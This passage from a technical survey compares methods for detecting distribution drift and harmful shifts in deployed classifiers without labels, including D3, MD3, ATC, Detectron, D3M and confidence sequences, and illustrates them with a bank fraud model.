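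Computing time is another limit, because MMD compares every pair of items. Two windows of 37,000 payments contain about 2.7 billion pairs, and each shuffle requires new sums over them. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), written at American Express, proposes splitting the windows into batches. With 5,000 items in 50 batches of 100, the number of comparisons falls about fiftyfold, and a t-test on the batch distances replaces the shuffling. In simulations, this gave more power than the unbatched test for the same computing time, but MMD missed more changes when the batches were small. Detectors vary widely in how much computing time they need. *Examining Computational Performance of Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (Werner, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measured four on real data. The slowest combination made the whole system take 20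 times as long as without a detector, while the fastest added 1%.

### Training a classifier to tell old from new

If the old and new inputs follow the same distribution, no classifier can tell them apart better than chance. The Discriminative Drift Detector (D3), which Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection with a Discriminative Classifier*, uses this fact to test for drift. It labels the older items in its window 0 and the newer ones 1, trains a logistic regression to predict these labels, and measures the AUROC. If the AUROC is at least 0.70, D3 signals drift and discards the old items. Otherwise it drops a few of the oldest items and repeats the test when the window has refilled.

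By default, D3 compares 100 old items with only 10 new ones. Samples this small make the AUROC very noisy. With no change at all, its standard deviation is about 0.096, so even on held-out items it would reach 0.70 in roughly 2% of checks. At 10,000 payments a day, D3 would run hundreds of checks and raise well over a dozen false alarms daily. (Repeated testing affects every detector on an endless stream, but it is severe here.)

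Larger windows would remove the noise, but small changes would never reach the fixed threshold. If a share ε of the new items is perfectly recognisable and the rest look like old ones, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + ε/2. For a change in 1% of the stream, this is 0.505 however much data the operator collects. To reach 0.70, at least 40% of the new items must be recognisable. A threshold that falls towards 0.5 as the windows grow would avoid this problem.

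The type of classifier also affects which changes can be detected. Logistic regression can only separate the windows with a straight boundary, and in simulations by Hinder and colleagues it did no better than guessing on the two datasets where only the relationship between features changed. A random forest did better on one of them, and a nearest-neighbour classifier did best on the other but worst on a simple shift. An operator who has some idea of what a harmful change would look like can choose a classifier suited to detecting it.

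### How the detectors compare

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) was an early comparison of methods for detecting changes in input data. It tested them by applying various changes to several datasets, at different strengths and to different shares of the data. The best method used a pre-trained classifier to compress each input before running a two-sample test. Rabanser and colleagues also found that classifiers trained to separate old from new data helped to characterise a change and judge whether it was harmful, because they can pick out the inputs that look least like the old ones.

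Such comparisons are difficult on real streams because nobody knows exactly when the streams changed. Many studies instead retrain a predictive model after each alarm and measure its accuracy. Gözüaçık and colleagues did this on eight datasets and found that D3 had the best average rank, 1.38, ahead of ADWIN at 2.25 and DDM at 3.13, both of which use labels. But the retrained model received a label after every prediction, and frequent retraining can raise accuracy even if the alarms are meaningless.

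Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, found this bias on most of their 11 real streams. One stream, Outdoor Objects, has 40 classes, but its items are ordered so that predicting the previous item's class is right about 90% of the time. A detector that keeps resetting the model does well on this stream because the model learns to repeat the latest class.

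Only one of the streams had both known moments of change and stable periods in between. It contains 52,848 measurements of insects' wingbeats, with five abrupt changes that experimenters caused by changing the temperature. The table gives the results for each detector's best settings.

| Detector | What it compares | Changes missed, of 5 | Items until detection | Items between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
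| D3 | Whether a classifier can separate old from new | 3 | 92 | 20,664 |
| BNDM | Each feature separately | 0 | 146 | 4,927 |
| SPLL | Fit of new items to clusters of old ones | 1 | 133 | 5,185 |
| CSDDM | Old and new items within each cluster | 0 | 220 | 2,328 |
| OCDD | Share of new items that look like outliers | 1 | 340 | 3,348 |
| IBDD | Mean squared difference | 2 | 211 | 2,451 |
| UDetect | Spread of the features | 1 | 248 | 1,446 |

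Lukats and colleagues rank D3 first by a wide margin. Their score divides the time between false alarms by the time to detection, then multiplies the result by the share of changes caught. D3 missed three changes but still ranked first because its false alarms were so rare. It was run with a threshold of 0.80, which only a change in most of the stream would reliably reach, so the threshold probably explains the misses. BNDM looks safer for a bank that must not miss an attack, but at its false-alarm rate, 10,000 payments a day would produce about two false alarms daily.

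These figures are probably optimistic. The study chose the best settings using knowledge of the changes in the same stream, which an operator wouldn't have. D3's false alarm figure is also based on very few alarms, because the stream is only about two and a half times as long as the average interval between them. Across all the streams, window size was one of the settings that mattered most, and poor settings could make a detector useless. About half of the UDetect runs either never raised an alarm or raised one at regular intervals regardless of the data.

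A newer benchmark introduces changes into the data deliberately, so that they are known. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) took seven real datasets, shuffled each to remove any existing drift, and then introduced a change at a random point. They repeated this 50 times for each dataset and type of change, and tuned each detector on the six datasets it was not being tested on. Most of the detectors tracked a model's errors using immediately available labels, but one, ABCD(X), used only the inputs.

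| Abrupt change | Average rank of ABCD(X) |
|---|---|
| Features swap places | 1.0 |
| Items with high values of one feature disappear | 12.7 |
| One class becomes rarer | 13.1 |
| One class receives another's label | 13.1 |

ABCD(X) ranked first on every dataset when the drift swapped features, which changes nearly every input. It ranked near the bottom for the other three types of drift. One of these leaves the inputs unchanged, so a method that compares only inputs cannot detect it.

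The second row is more surprising, because Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that detectors without labels do better on changes to the features, yet ABCD(X) did badly on this one. The benchmark removed every item above the median of one feature. This creates a KS gap of 0.5 on that feature, so a KS test on it could reach its threshold with about 15 items in each window. ABCD(X) instead learns to compress and reconstruct the inputs and monitors the reconstruction error. The remaining items were all of a familiar kind, so they were probably as easy to reconstruct as before. A detector that uses only inputs can therefore miss even a large change in them if it monitors an unsuitable statistic.

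Shuffling also removes daily and seasonal patterns, which cause many false alarms in practice, so the benchmark is better evidence of what detectors can catch than of how often they would falsely alert an operator.

### Why harmless changes cause false alarms

The 5% false alarm rate of a two-sample test applies only when the inputs have not changed at all. The test is supposed to reject even when the change is harmless, and it does so more reliably as the windows grow.

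Harmless changes also tend to be larger than harmful ones in a problem like fraud. Suppose that in December 10% of payments move to amounts well above the usual range, and all of them are honest. The KS gap is about 0.1, and the test reaches its threshold with only 370 payments in each window, less than an hour's traffic. Detecting a change in 1% of payments requires a hundred times as many. Christmas shopping would therefore set off the detector long before a small attack could.

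Longer windows increase the power to detect attacks, but they also reveal smaller harmless changes. With a month of payments in each window, the KS threshold is about 0.0035, so a new supermarket that attracts half a percent of all payments could trigger an alarm.

*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) calls unsupervised change detection unreliable because it produces so many false alarms. Gözüaçık and colleagues acknowledge that D3 signals drift unnecessarily when the inputs change but the rule linking them to labels does not. An operator can reduce false alarms by testing only the features that matter to the model, or by using a signal more closely tied to the model's errors.

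### Which changes can the windows register?

A good statistic can still miss a change if the detector compares the wrong periods. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, work out exactly when this happens. They assume that the statistic is zero only for identical distributions and that data is unlimited, so there is no sampling noise.

Let p(t) be the share of some kind of input at time t. A detector with two windows compares averages of p over periods of time, and it registers nothing exactly when

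average of p over W₁ = average of p over W₂

for every kind of input and every pair of windows (W₁, W₂) that it compares. The windows cover every possible change only if this condition forces p to be constant. None of the three usual choices of reference window achieves this, even if the detector updates after every item.

| Reference window | Changes it cannot register |
|---|---|
| Fixed | After the reference period, a cycle as long as the current window, with the same average as the reference period |
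| Growing | Variation within the initial reference period, if p then stays at that period's average |
| Sliding, next to the current window and of equal length | A cycle as long as the window |

Two adjacent one-week windows each contain five weekdays and a weekend, so a regular weekly cycle has the same average in both. Detectors that update only once per block of data can also miss changes that average out within a block.

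Combining detectors helps because a change goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it. Sliding windows of seven days and five days both miss a daily cycle, but only the seven-day window misses a weekly one. In this idealised setting, a sliding and a growing reference together miss no change. The sliding reference misses only a repeating cycle, and the growing one misses only a p that eventually stays constant. A p that repeats and eventually stays constant must be constant throughout.

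Hinder and colleagues checked the theory on simulated streams of 1,000 items, using MMD and 500 runs for each setting. The results matched the predictions with one exception. They note that testing whether the data depend on arrival time within a single window avoids this kind of gap, because it does not average two separate periods. According to their earlier survey, such tests usually need more data to reach the same certainty.

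A detector with a sliding reference can also miss slow changes when data is limited. Suppose online shopping's share of all payments grows by one percentage point over 100 days. Two adjacent one-week windows differ by only about 0.0007, a tenth of the KS threshold for windows of that size, so the detector is unlikely to raise an alarm at any point. A fixed reference would eventually show the full difference of 0.01, which is above the threshold. But harmless changes since deployment also add to the difference from a fixed reference, so after a year the detector may raise alarms almost constantly.

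With a sliding reference, an abrupt change is also detectable for only a short time. Once both windows contain only data from after the change, they look alike again, even if the model is still failing. The difference is greatest when the boundary between the windows falls exactly at the change. If only half of the current window comes after the change, the difference is half as large, and the KS test needs four times as many items to detect it.

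An operator can also choose a gap on purpose. Hinder and colleagues did this when using pressure measurements to find leaks in a water distribution network. Water demand follows daily and weekly cycles, which change the pressure even when the pipes have no fault. They used a detector that tracks the MMD between two adjacent windows and detects the characteristic rise and fall as an abrupt change passes through them. It detected the weekends when the windows were one day long, but one-week windows cancelled out the weekly cycle, so it mainly detected the leak.

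The bank could use one-week windows to ignore weekend shopping in the same way. December shopping would still set off an alarm because it does not follow a weekly cycle.

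## How can a detector respond only to changes that hurt the model?

Comparing inputs doesn't involve the model, so it can't show whether a change harms it. An operator without labels can still measure the model's confidence in its predictions and how often comparable models would predict something else.

### Inputs near the decision boundary

A classifier divides inputs into regions, one for each class, and the border between them is its decision boundary. A small difference in the input can change the prediction near the boundary, so errors tend to cluster there. Sethi and Kantardzic's method, Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), tracks the share of inputs in the margin, a band around the boundary. For example, a linear support vector machine computes a score w·x + b and predicts the class from its sign. Its margin contains all inputs with |w·x + b| ≤ 1.

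Some classifiers, such as decision trees, have no built-in margin. For these, Sethi and Kantardzic train 20 trees, each on a random half of the features, and average their class probabilities. An input lies in the margin if the more likely class gets at most 75%.

MD3 updates a running average after each input:

Mₜ = λMₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)Sₜ, with λ = (N − 1)/N,

where Sₜ is 1 if the input lies in the margin and 0 otherwise. With N = 500, each new input has a weight of 1/500. The labelled training data provide the normal level of M and its standard deviation. MD3 raises an alarm when M moves away from the normal level, in either direction, by more than a chosen number of standard deviations (two in the experiments). It then requests labels for the next batch of inputs and retrains the model only if accuracy has fallen. The alarm itself needs no labels, but the check that follows does.

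Sethi and Kantardzic simulated several changes and compared margin density with the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the inputs have changed. The table gives their results for a support vector machine, with the distance scaled from 0 to 1.

| Simulated change | Rise in error rate | Change in margin density | Distance between old and new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs move away from the boundary | 0 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
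| Inputs move towards the boundary | 0.05 | +0.42 | 0.58 |
| An irrelevant feature changes | 0 | +0.02 | 0.27 |
| One useful feature changes | 0.19 | +0.43 | 0.33 |
| All features change together | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.69 |

The first two changes are equally large, so an input monitor can't distinguish them, but only the harmful one moves many inputs into the margin. The last change raises the error rate by 50 percentage points but barely changes the number of inputs there, because the inputs land well inside the wrong region.

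Sethi and Kantardzic found the same pattern when they altered six real datasets. They swapped values among either the quarter of features most informative about the class, which was harmful to the model, or the least informative quarter, which was harmless. MD3 detected the harmful swap in all six datasets, with one false alarm. It raised no alarms after the harmless swaps, while a detector based on the Hellinger distance raised 12.

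This experiment suits MD3 because the unchanged features conflict with the changed ones, which pushes inputs into the margin. If every useful feature changes together, there is no such conflict. Sethi and Kantardzic consider this rare in practice. It may rarely happen by accident, but an adversary has good reason to cause it, and MD3 has failed against a simulated adversary.

### From confidence to an error rate

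Margin density shows that the model faces more doubtful cases, but not how many errors it makes. Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), turns confidence into an estimated error rate. Let c(x) be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts. ATC first uses labelled reference data to find a threshold t such that

share of reference inputs with c(x) < t = error rate on the reference data.

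It then estimates

error rate on new data ≈ share of new inputs with c(x) < t.

Suppose the reference data contain ten items, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.55. The model is wrong on two of them, the ones at 0.86 and 0.55, so its error rate is 20%. The threshold t must therefore have two items below it, and 0.70 meets this condition. If four of the next ten items have a confidence below 0.70, ATC estimates an error rate of 40%.

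The threshold doesn't pick out the actual errors. The item at 0.86 is wrong but lies above it, and the item at 0.66 is right but lies below. These two mistakes cancel out, and in general the estimate is correct exactly when

share of inputs that are wrong and above t = share that are right and below t.

The choice of t guarantees this balance on the reference data, but on new data it is an assumption. In the supermarket example, the frauds leave every confidence unchanged, so ATC still estimates an error rate of 0.7% when the true rate is 1.3%.

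Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested three earlier accuracy estimators on a wide range of image benchmarks. The estimates were accurate on average, but they usually overestimated accuracy, and the overestimate grew as the true error rate rose.

### A sharper signal that needs the labels

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, use a measure that sounds similar but requires labels. Their index is

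u = 1 − (probability the model gives to the correct class).

If the model gives a payment a 30% chance of being fraudulent, u is 0.7 if the payment is fraudulent and 0.3 if it is honest. Without the label, the operator can't tell which value applies.

Their detector, PUDD, sorts recent items into a histogram, with all misclassified items in one bin and correctly classified items divided among several others according to u. It tries every split of the recent stream into an older and a newer part, and uses a chi-square test to check whether the two histograms differ by more than chance would explain. Lu and colleagues prove that if the histograms are identical, so are the error rates. But equal error rates don't imply identical histograms, so PUDD can raise an alarm while the error rate is steady, for instance when honest payments that used to get a 1% fraud score start getting 40%.

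Lu and colleagues regard this as an early warning. It is useful if errors follow, but otherwise it counts here as a false alarm. In their experiments, a classifier that learned throughout the stream was most accurate with PUDD in 17 of 24 comparisons against seven other detectors. As in the tests of D3, accuracy after retraining is weak evidence that the alarms were correct.

An operator could do without labels by using the predicted class instead of the correct one, which turns u into 1 − c(x). But the theorem would no longer apply, because the operator would not know which items belong in the error bin.

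### Confident errors

MD3, ATC and any label-free version of PUDD assume that a model has low confidence when it is wrong. This is often true on familiar data, but less reliably so after a change. One reason is that a linear classifier's score grows with distance from the decision boundary, so an input unlike anything in the training data can get a confidence close to 100%. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) cites a large comparison of uncertainty estimates in which every method got worse as the inputs moved further from the training data.

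A model's confidence doesn't indicate whether its accuracy has fallen when only P(Y|X) changes, as Sanderink showed by permuting labels. Confidence can also fall without any loss of accuracy. If a bank starts serving a new group of customers, the model may be unsure about their payments and still classify them correctly. MD3 would then raise a false alarm, and ATC would overestimate the error rate.

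### A student that copies the model

Disagreement between models provides some evidence of error that doesn't depend on their confidence. With two classes, if two models disagree about an input, exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least their rate of disagreement, whatever the true labels are. If they disagree on 10% of new inputs, at least one of them has an error rate of 5% or more. But disagreement doesn't reveal which model is wrong, and two models that always agree may both be wrong.

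*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea with a "student" model, trained on the same inputs as the deployed "teacher" model but with the teacher's predictions in place of the correct labels. Once the teacher is in use, STUDD records a 1 when the two models disagree and a 0 when they agree, and feeds these values into the Page-Hinkley test. The test keeps a running total of how far each value exceeds the average so far, minus a small allowance. It raises an alarm when the total climbs more than a set threshold above its lowest point. Suppose disagreement rises to 3% after a long period at 1%, with an allowance of 0.001 and a threshold of 50. The total then grows by about 0.019 per payment, so the alarm comes after roughly 2,600 payments.

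Cerqueira and colleagues tested STUDD on 19 data streams, retraining the model on fresh labels after every alarm. STUDD needed fewer labels than any other detector, but it had the worst average rank for predictive performance among the four label-free methods. On a stream of insect measurements with an abrupt change, it matched a detector that had every label. On a stream of bicycle rentals it never raised an alarm, and the model ended with a kappa score of 0.02 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.31 when a detector with labels was used.

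A feature-by-feature KS test did even better on the bicycle stream, at 0.33, but only because it raised alarms so often that the model used 98% of the stream's labels. Retraining on a fixed schedule gave the same score.

STUDD raises no alarm in this case because the student learns to copy the teacher, including its mistakes, so it will usually pass the same frauds. The two tend to disagree only on inputs where the copy is imprecise, and a harmful change need not move the data toward those inputs.

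### Models trained to disagree

Detectron, the method of Ginsberg and colleagues, deliberately looks for models that disagree. It trains new models of the same type as the deployed model f to fit the old labelled data and to contradict f on a batch of m new inputs. The training loss is proportional to

(sum of ordinary losses on old data) + λ × (sum of disagreement losses on new inputs), with λ = 1/(m + 1).

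With two classes, the disagreement loss is the ordinary loss with f's prediction flipped. With more classes, it pushes probability away from the class f predicts and spreads it over the others. The small λ gives the old data priority, because contradicting f on all m new inputs counts for only m/(m + 1), which is less than getting one more old item right.

The test then works as follows:

1. Train a model to disagree with f on the new batch, and stop early if its accuracy on other old data drops by more than 5%.
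2. Remove the inputs on which it disagrees, train another model on the rest, and continue up to five models.
3. Record φ, the share of the batch on which at least one model disagreed with f.
4. Do the same for many batches of old inputs that f has not seen, 100 by default, to find out how large φ gets when nothing has changed.
5. Raise an alarm if φ for the new batch exceeds 95% of the values from old batches.

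Suppose customers start to pay through a new app, and the old data contain no similar payments. A model that classifies all these payments as fraudulent can fit the old data as well as f does, so φ is high. Now suppose evening supermarket payments double in December. The old data contain thousands of such payments labelled honest, so a model that contradicted f on them would fit the old data badly, and φ stays low. Detectron can therefore ignore a large but familiar change. For the same reason, it will miss fraudsters who imitate supermarket shoppers.

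Ginsberg and colleagues prove that a stricter version of the test detects only real changes in the inputs. That version trains on half of the new batch and measures disagreement on the other half, which leaves too little data when batches are small. Detectron trains and measures disagreement on the whole batch, and relies on the old batches having been treated the same way.

Detectron can work with very few inputs. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue, and a model trained on slides from some hospitals does worse on slides from another. From ten images, Detectron detected the new hospital 97% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, while the best competing method detected it 42% of the time. In a separate experiment on photographs, the classifier was more accurate on the images where all the models agreed than on the full set, so disagreement was associated with errors.

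These tests compared a harmful change with no change, so they show that Detectron is sensitive to harmful changes, but not that it avoids raising an alarm when a change is harmless. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that it may miss harmful shifts if the deployed model comes from too restricted a class, since the new models share its limits. Detectron also needs the original training data and must train again for every new batch.

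### An upper limit on the error rate

Rosenfeld and Garg use deliberate disagreement to limit how bad the model's error could be. For two models h and h′, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

Δ(h, h′) = (disagreement on new data) − (disagreement on old data).

Suppose the same true rule y* gives the correct label of every old and new input. A model's disagreement with y* is simply its error rate, so

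error of f on new data = error of f on old data + Δ(f, y*).

The last term is unknown because y* is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic, a simple model h′ that agrees with f on old data and disagrees with it on new data as much as possible. They assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true rule. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ old error + Δ(f, h′) + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm)),

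where n and m are the numbers of old and new inputs, and the first two terms on the right come from these samples.

Suppose the critic disagrees with the fraud model on 1% of 10,000 old payments and 4% of 10,000 new ones. For δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.7% + 3% + 2.7% = 6.4%. The sampling term, 2.7%, is more than four times the 0.6-point rise (from 0.7% to 1.3%) that the bank wants to detect. Reducing it to 0.6 points would take about 208,000 payments in each sample, or three weeks of new data. The method is better suited to detecting large losses of accuracy. On the image benchmarks, the limit held almost every time, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%.

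Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption about the critic is nearly equivalent to the result. The assumption is plausible because the true rule does not depend on f, whereas the critic is built to contradict f. Fraudsters undermine this argument. They look for payments that the model passes and make them fraudulent, so the correct labels now depend on the model's mistakes. They may also change the labels of familiar kinds of payment, in which case no single rule y* covers both the old and the new data.

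### D3M: calibrating in advance

Detectron and the critic both need the old training data whenever they run. Hospitals may be unable to keep patient records for that purpose, and small devices may lack the space to store the data. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, which does all its training before deployment and so doesn't need the old data afterwards.

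1. Training. A neural network turns each input into a list of features. Its last layer is Bayesian: for each input, it outputs a bell curve over the possible scores of each class instead of a single score. The deployed model averages the class probabilities over these curves and predicts the most likely class.
2. Calibration. D3M takes a batch of m old inputs that it kept out of training. For each input, it draws random scores from the curves, converts them into probabilities and draws a class at random from those. One such set of m classes disagrees with the deployed model on some share of the batch. D3M draws 5,000 sets and keeps the largest share, the maximum disagreement rate. It repeats this for 1,000 batches and stores the results.
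3. Deployment. D3M computes the maximum disagreement rate for a batch of m new inputs in the same way. It raises an alarm if the result reaches the 1 − α quantile of the stored rates, which for α = 0.10 is the level that 90% of old batches stay at or below.

Suppose the model's confidence is 98% on every old input and m is 50. A random draw then disagrees with the model on 2% of inputs on average, and the highest disagreement rate among 5,000 draws is usually 12%. If confidence falls to 94% on a new batch, the highest rate is usually 20% or 22%, which is enough to raise an alarm.

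As the example suggests, D3M is closer to the confidence methods than its description implies, because in practice it also assumes that errors come with low confidence. It draws the class of each input independently, and at the standard setting the chance that a draw differs from the model's prediction is exactly 1 − c(x). The distribution of the maximum disagreement rate therefore depends only on the confidences in the batch. A "temperature" setting can soften the probabilities first, but they still come from the same scores.

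### How well D3M works

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with Detectron and six other detectors at a significance level of 0.10. Besides Camelyon17, they used CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs chosen to resemble the CIFAR-10 collection, and the UCI Heart Disease data, in which the patients change from those in Cleveland and Hungary to those in Switzerland and Long Beach. All three changes reduce accuracy. The table shows power with 50 unlabelled samples. The last row gives figures from Ginsberg and colleagues for a variant of Detectron that Nguyen and colleagues left out. This variant tests how evenly the models' combined predictions are spread over the classes.

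| Detector | Camelyon17 | CIFAR-10.1 | UCI Heart Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Detectron | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Detectron, entropy variant | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The comparison is biased towards D3M. The Detectron figures are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues measured at a significance level of 0.05, so D3M was allowed twice as many false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly for high power, and counted only runs with a false alarm rate below 0.10 on old data. Even so, D3M's results on the heart data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.33 across ten runs. With 200 samples, though, its power was at least 0.99 on all three datasets.

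Nguyen and colleagues used hospital records to test how detectors respond to harmless changes, which power does not measure. Their data cover more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained it on records from before 2018 and checked it every half-year until 2021, and its performance hardly fell. D3M, using batches of 200 patients and a significance level of 0.05, rarely raised an alarm, while other detectors did so more often.

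In a second test, they trained the model only on patients aged 18 to 52, then mixed in growing numbers of patients over 85. Performance clearly fell, and D3M and the other detectors all picked up the change.

Together, the two tests are the most direct evidence here that a detector can separate harmful from harmless change. However, they cover only one prediction task, neither involved an adversary, and the harmful change was a relatively easy kind to detect. About 8% of the oldest patients died within 14 days, compared with fewer than 1% of the youngest, so many of the older patients were probably difficult cases on which the model had low confidence.

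### What D3M's guarantees assume

Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised D3M. It searches all models of a given type whose error on old data is at most ε and finds the one that disagrees most with f, instead of drawing classes at random. The proofs assume that there are two classes, that the true labelling rule belongs to the same type of model, and that this rule doesn't change. Fraudsters who imitate honest shoppers break the last assumption.

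The guarantees also apply to a proxy for degradation. The appendix calls a shift "deteriorating" if some model does well on the old data but disagrees with f more often on the new data than on the old. If f has got worse, such a model exists under these assumptions, because the true rule is such a model. But one can also exist when f still works well. If f classifies payments from the new app perfectly, another model that labels them all fraudulent may still fit the old data, which would make the shift count as deteriorating. The limit on false alarms does not cover this case.

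A lemma in the appendix is meant to show when a rise in disagreement proves that f has got worse. It assumes that the total variation distance between old and new inputs is at most κ, and requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε). But total variation distance limits how much the probability of any event can change, so the probability that the two models disagree can rise by at most κ. The lemma's condition therefore can't be met if ε is above zero, and the lemma can't be used to infer lost accuracy from a rise in disagreement.

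The guarantee of high power also requires the largest possible disagreement with f to be greater on the new data than on the old. Otherwise, the power is at most on the order of the false alarm rate, however many samples the operator collects. The proofs guarantee this increase only when some model's disagreement with f rises by more than 2ε.

For the fraud model, with ε set to its error rate of 0.7%, that means a rise of more than 1.4 percentage points. A new kind of fraud that makes up 0.6% of the stream can't produce such a rise, even if it looks nothing like any earlier payment. Models that fit the old data can already disagree with f on up to 1.4% of old payments, so disagreement on the new fraud can go undetected.

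Even if all these assumptions hold, the false alarm rate applies to a single batch. At a significance level of 0.10, a bank that tested its payments in batches of 200 could expect about five false alarms a day.

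## How can an alarm on an endless stream keep false alarms bounded?

Testing less often only postpones the false alarms. Suppose the bank runs a single test each day with a 5% false alarm rate, and nothing ever changes. If the days are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n days is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If a test with a 5% false alarm rate runs once a day on a stream that isn't drifting, and each day's result is independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and 99% after three months. The chance of a whole year without a false alarm is less than one in 100 million.

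The operator could instead retest all the data since deployment every day. Successive results would then be similar, so false alarms would build up more slowly, but they would still be certain to come. This is because the gap between a running average and its true value, measured in standard errors, eventually passes any fixed threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with an ordinary lower bound that should fail 10% of the time. The bound failed at that rate when they checked it once, at any sample size. When they rechecked it as the data arrived, the share of runs with at least one failure soon passed 10%.

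One remedy is to split the 5% among all future tests, giving the i-th test a share proportional to 1/i². Halving the share with each test would also keep the total within 5%, but the thirtieth test would then have an allowed error rate of about 5 in 100 billion. The number of standard errors needed to raise an alarm would grow as fast as the standard error shrinks, so more data would never make the test more sensitive. The 1/i² split avoids this problem, but it is still stricter than necessary because it ignores that successive tests share most of their data.

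### Bounds that hold at all times at once

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, that solves the problem directly. Write θₜ for the true value at time t and Cₜ for the interval. An ordinary confidence interval guarantees

for every t: P(θₜ is in Cₜ) ≥ 1 − α,

while a confidence sequence guarantees

P(for every t: θₜ is in Cₜ) ≥ 1 − α.

As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out, a confidence sequence differs from a series of ordinary confidence intervals only in that "for every t" is inside the probability. The operator can check the sequence after each payment and stop at any time, and the chance that it has ever been wrong is still at most α.

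The price is a wider interval. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a formula for the average of t independent values that vary no more than a standard normal variable:

average ± 1.7 × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t).

For α = 0.05 and 10,000 values, this interval is about 2.1 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval. Only the ln ln(2t) term allows for checking the stream indefinitely, and it rises from 2.3 at 10,000 values to 2.8 at ten million. Howard and colleagues also compute a tighter version numerically, which stays within twice the ordinary width over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

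An imaginary gambler shows why such bounds are possible. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use this idea to test whether a model's risk exceeds a limit τ. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that errors are more common than τ. After each label, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

G = 1 + λ(loss − τ),

where λ is the size of the bet. With τ = 1% and λ = 0.3, an error multiplies the wealth by about 1.3 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.997. If the true risk is 1% or less, the wealth does not grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality then says that it ever reaches $20 with a probability of at most 1/20. An operator who raises the alarm at $20 therefore has a lifetime false alarm rate of at most 5%. To get a lower confidence bound on a constant risk, the operator can run one gambler against each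 possible value of it and rule out the values whose gamblers have reached $20.

### The running risk, with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply confidence sequences to the running risk, the average risk since deployment:

R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t.

Their rule needs labels. The operator computes an ordinary upper bound U₀ on the initial risk from labelled reference data, and a lower confidence sequence Lₜ for the running risk from the labelled stream. The alarm goes off when

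Lₜ > U₀ + ε,

where ε is the tolerance. Suppose the running risk has never exceeded R₀ + ε. A false alarm is then possible only if Lₜ has at some point been above the true running risk or U₀ is below the true initial risk. If these have probabilities of at most 2.5% each, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

Suppose the tolerance for the fraud model is 0.3 percentage points. U₀, calculated from a month of labelled reference payments, is about 0.73%, so the alarm line is 1.03%. If the model has had an error rate of 1.3% since its first day, and the confidence sequence is twice as wide as an ordinary interval, the alarm comes after about 27,000 payments, or just under three days.

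The proof allows the data to change in any way, but the confidence sequence must remain valid when the risk changes. Some of the tightest confidence sequences assume that every loss has the same expected value. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use one from Howard and colleagues that allows the expected loss to drift and becomes narrower when the losses vary little, as they do when errors are rare.

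In one experiment, a network was trained on clean handwritten digits, then given distorted ones and tested for a 10-point rise in its error rate. The alarm went off consistently when the digits were moved to one side, but not when they were blurred or had a zigzag drawn across them. Moving the digits was the only one of these changes that consistently harmed the network, although a person would find the moved digits the easiest to read.

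### Replacing the labels with a selector

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt this rule for streams without labels. They train a second model, the error estimator, on labelled data to predict how large the first model's error will be on each input. The simplest approach, which they call the plug-in method, uses these predictions in place of the true errors. But the predictions are poor. On four tabular datasets, the estimators explained at most 30% of the variation in the errors.

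Amoukou and colleagues rely instead on the estimator's ability to rank inputs. They use a threshold q to separate high true errors from low ones, and a threshold q̂ for the estimated error. A selector S equals 1 if an input's estimated error is above q̂, and 0 otherwise. To choose q and q̂, they try many pairs on labelled data, discard those where 20% or more of the selected inputs have a low true error, and keep the pair that selects the largest share of the inputs with high true error.

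Write E for the true error, P₀ for probabilities in the reference data and P̄ₜ for the average of the probabilities in the stream up to time t. The quantity of interest is P̄ₜ(E > q), the rate of high errors, which the operator cannot observe. The derivation replaces it with something observable in four steps:

1. Every high error is either selected or missed: P̄ₜ(E > q) = P̄ₜ(S = 1, E > q) + P̄ₜ(S = 0, E > q).
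2. Dropping the missed errors can only lower the total: P̄ₜ(E > q) ≥ P̄ₜ(S = 1, E > q).
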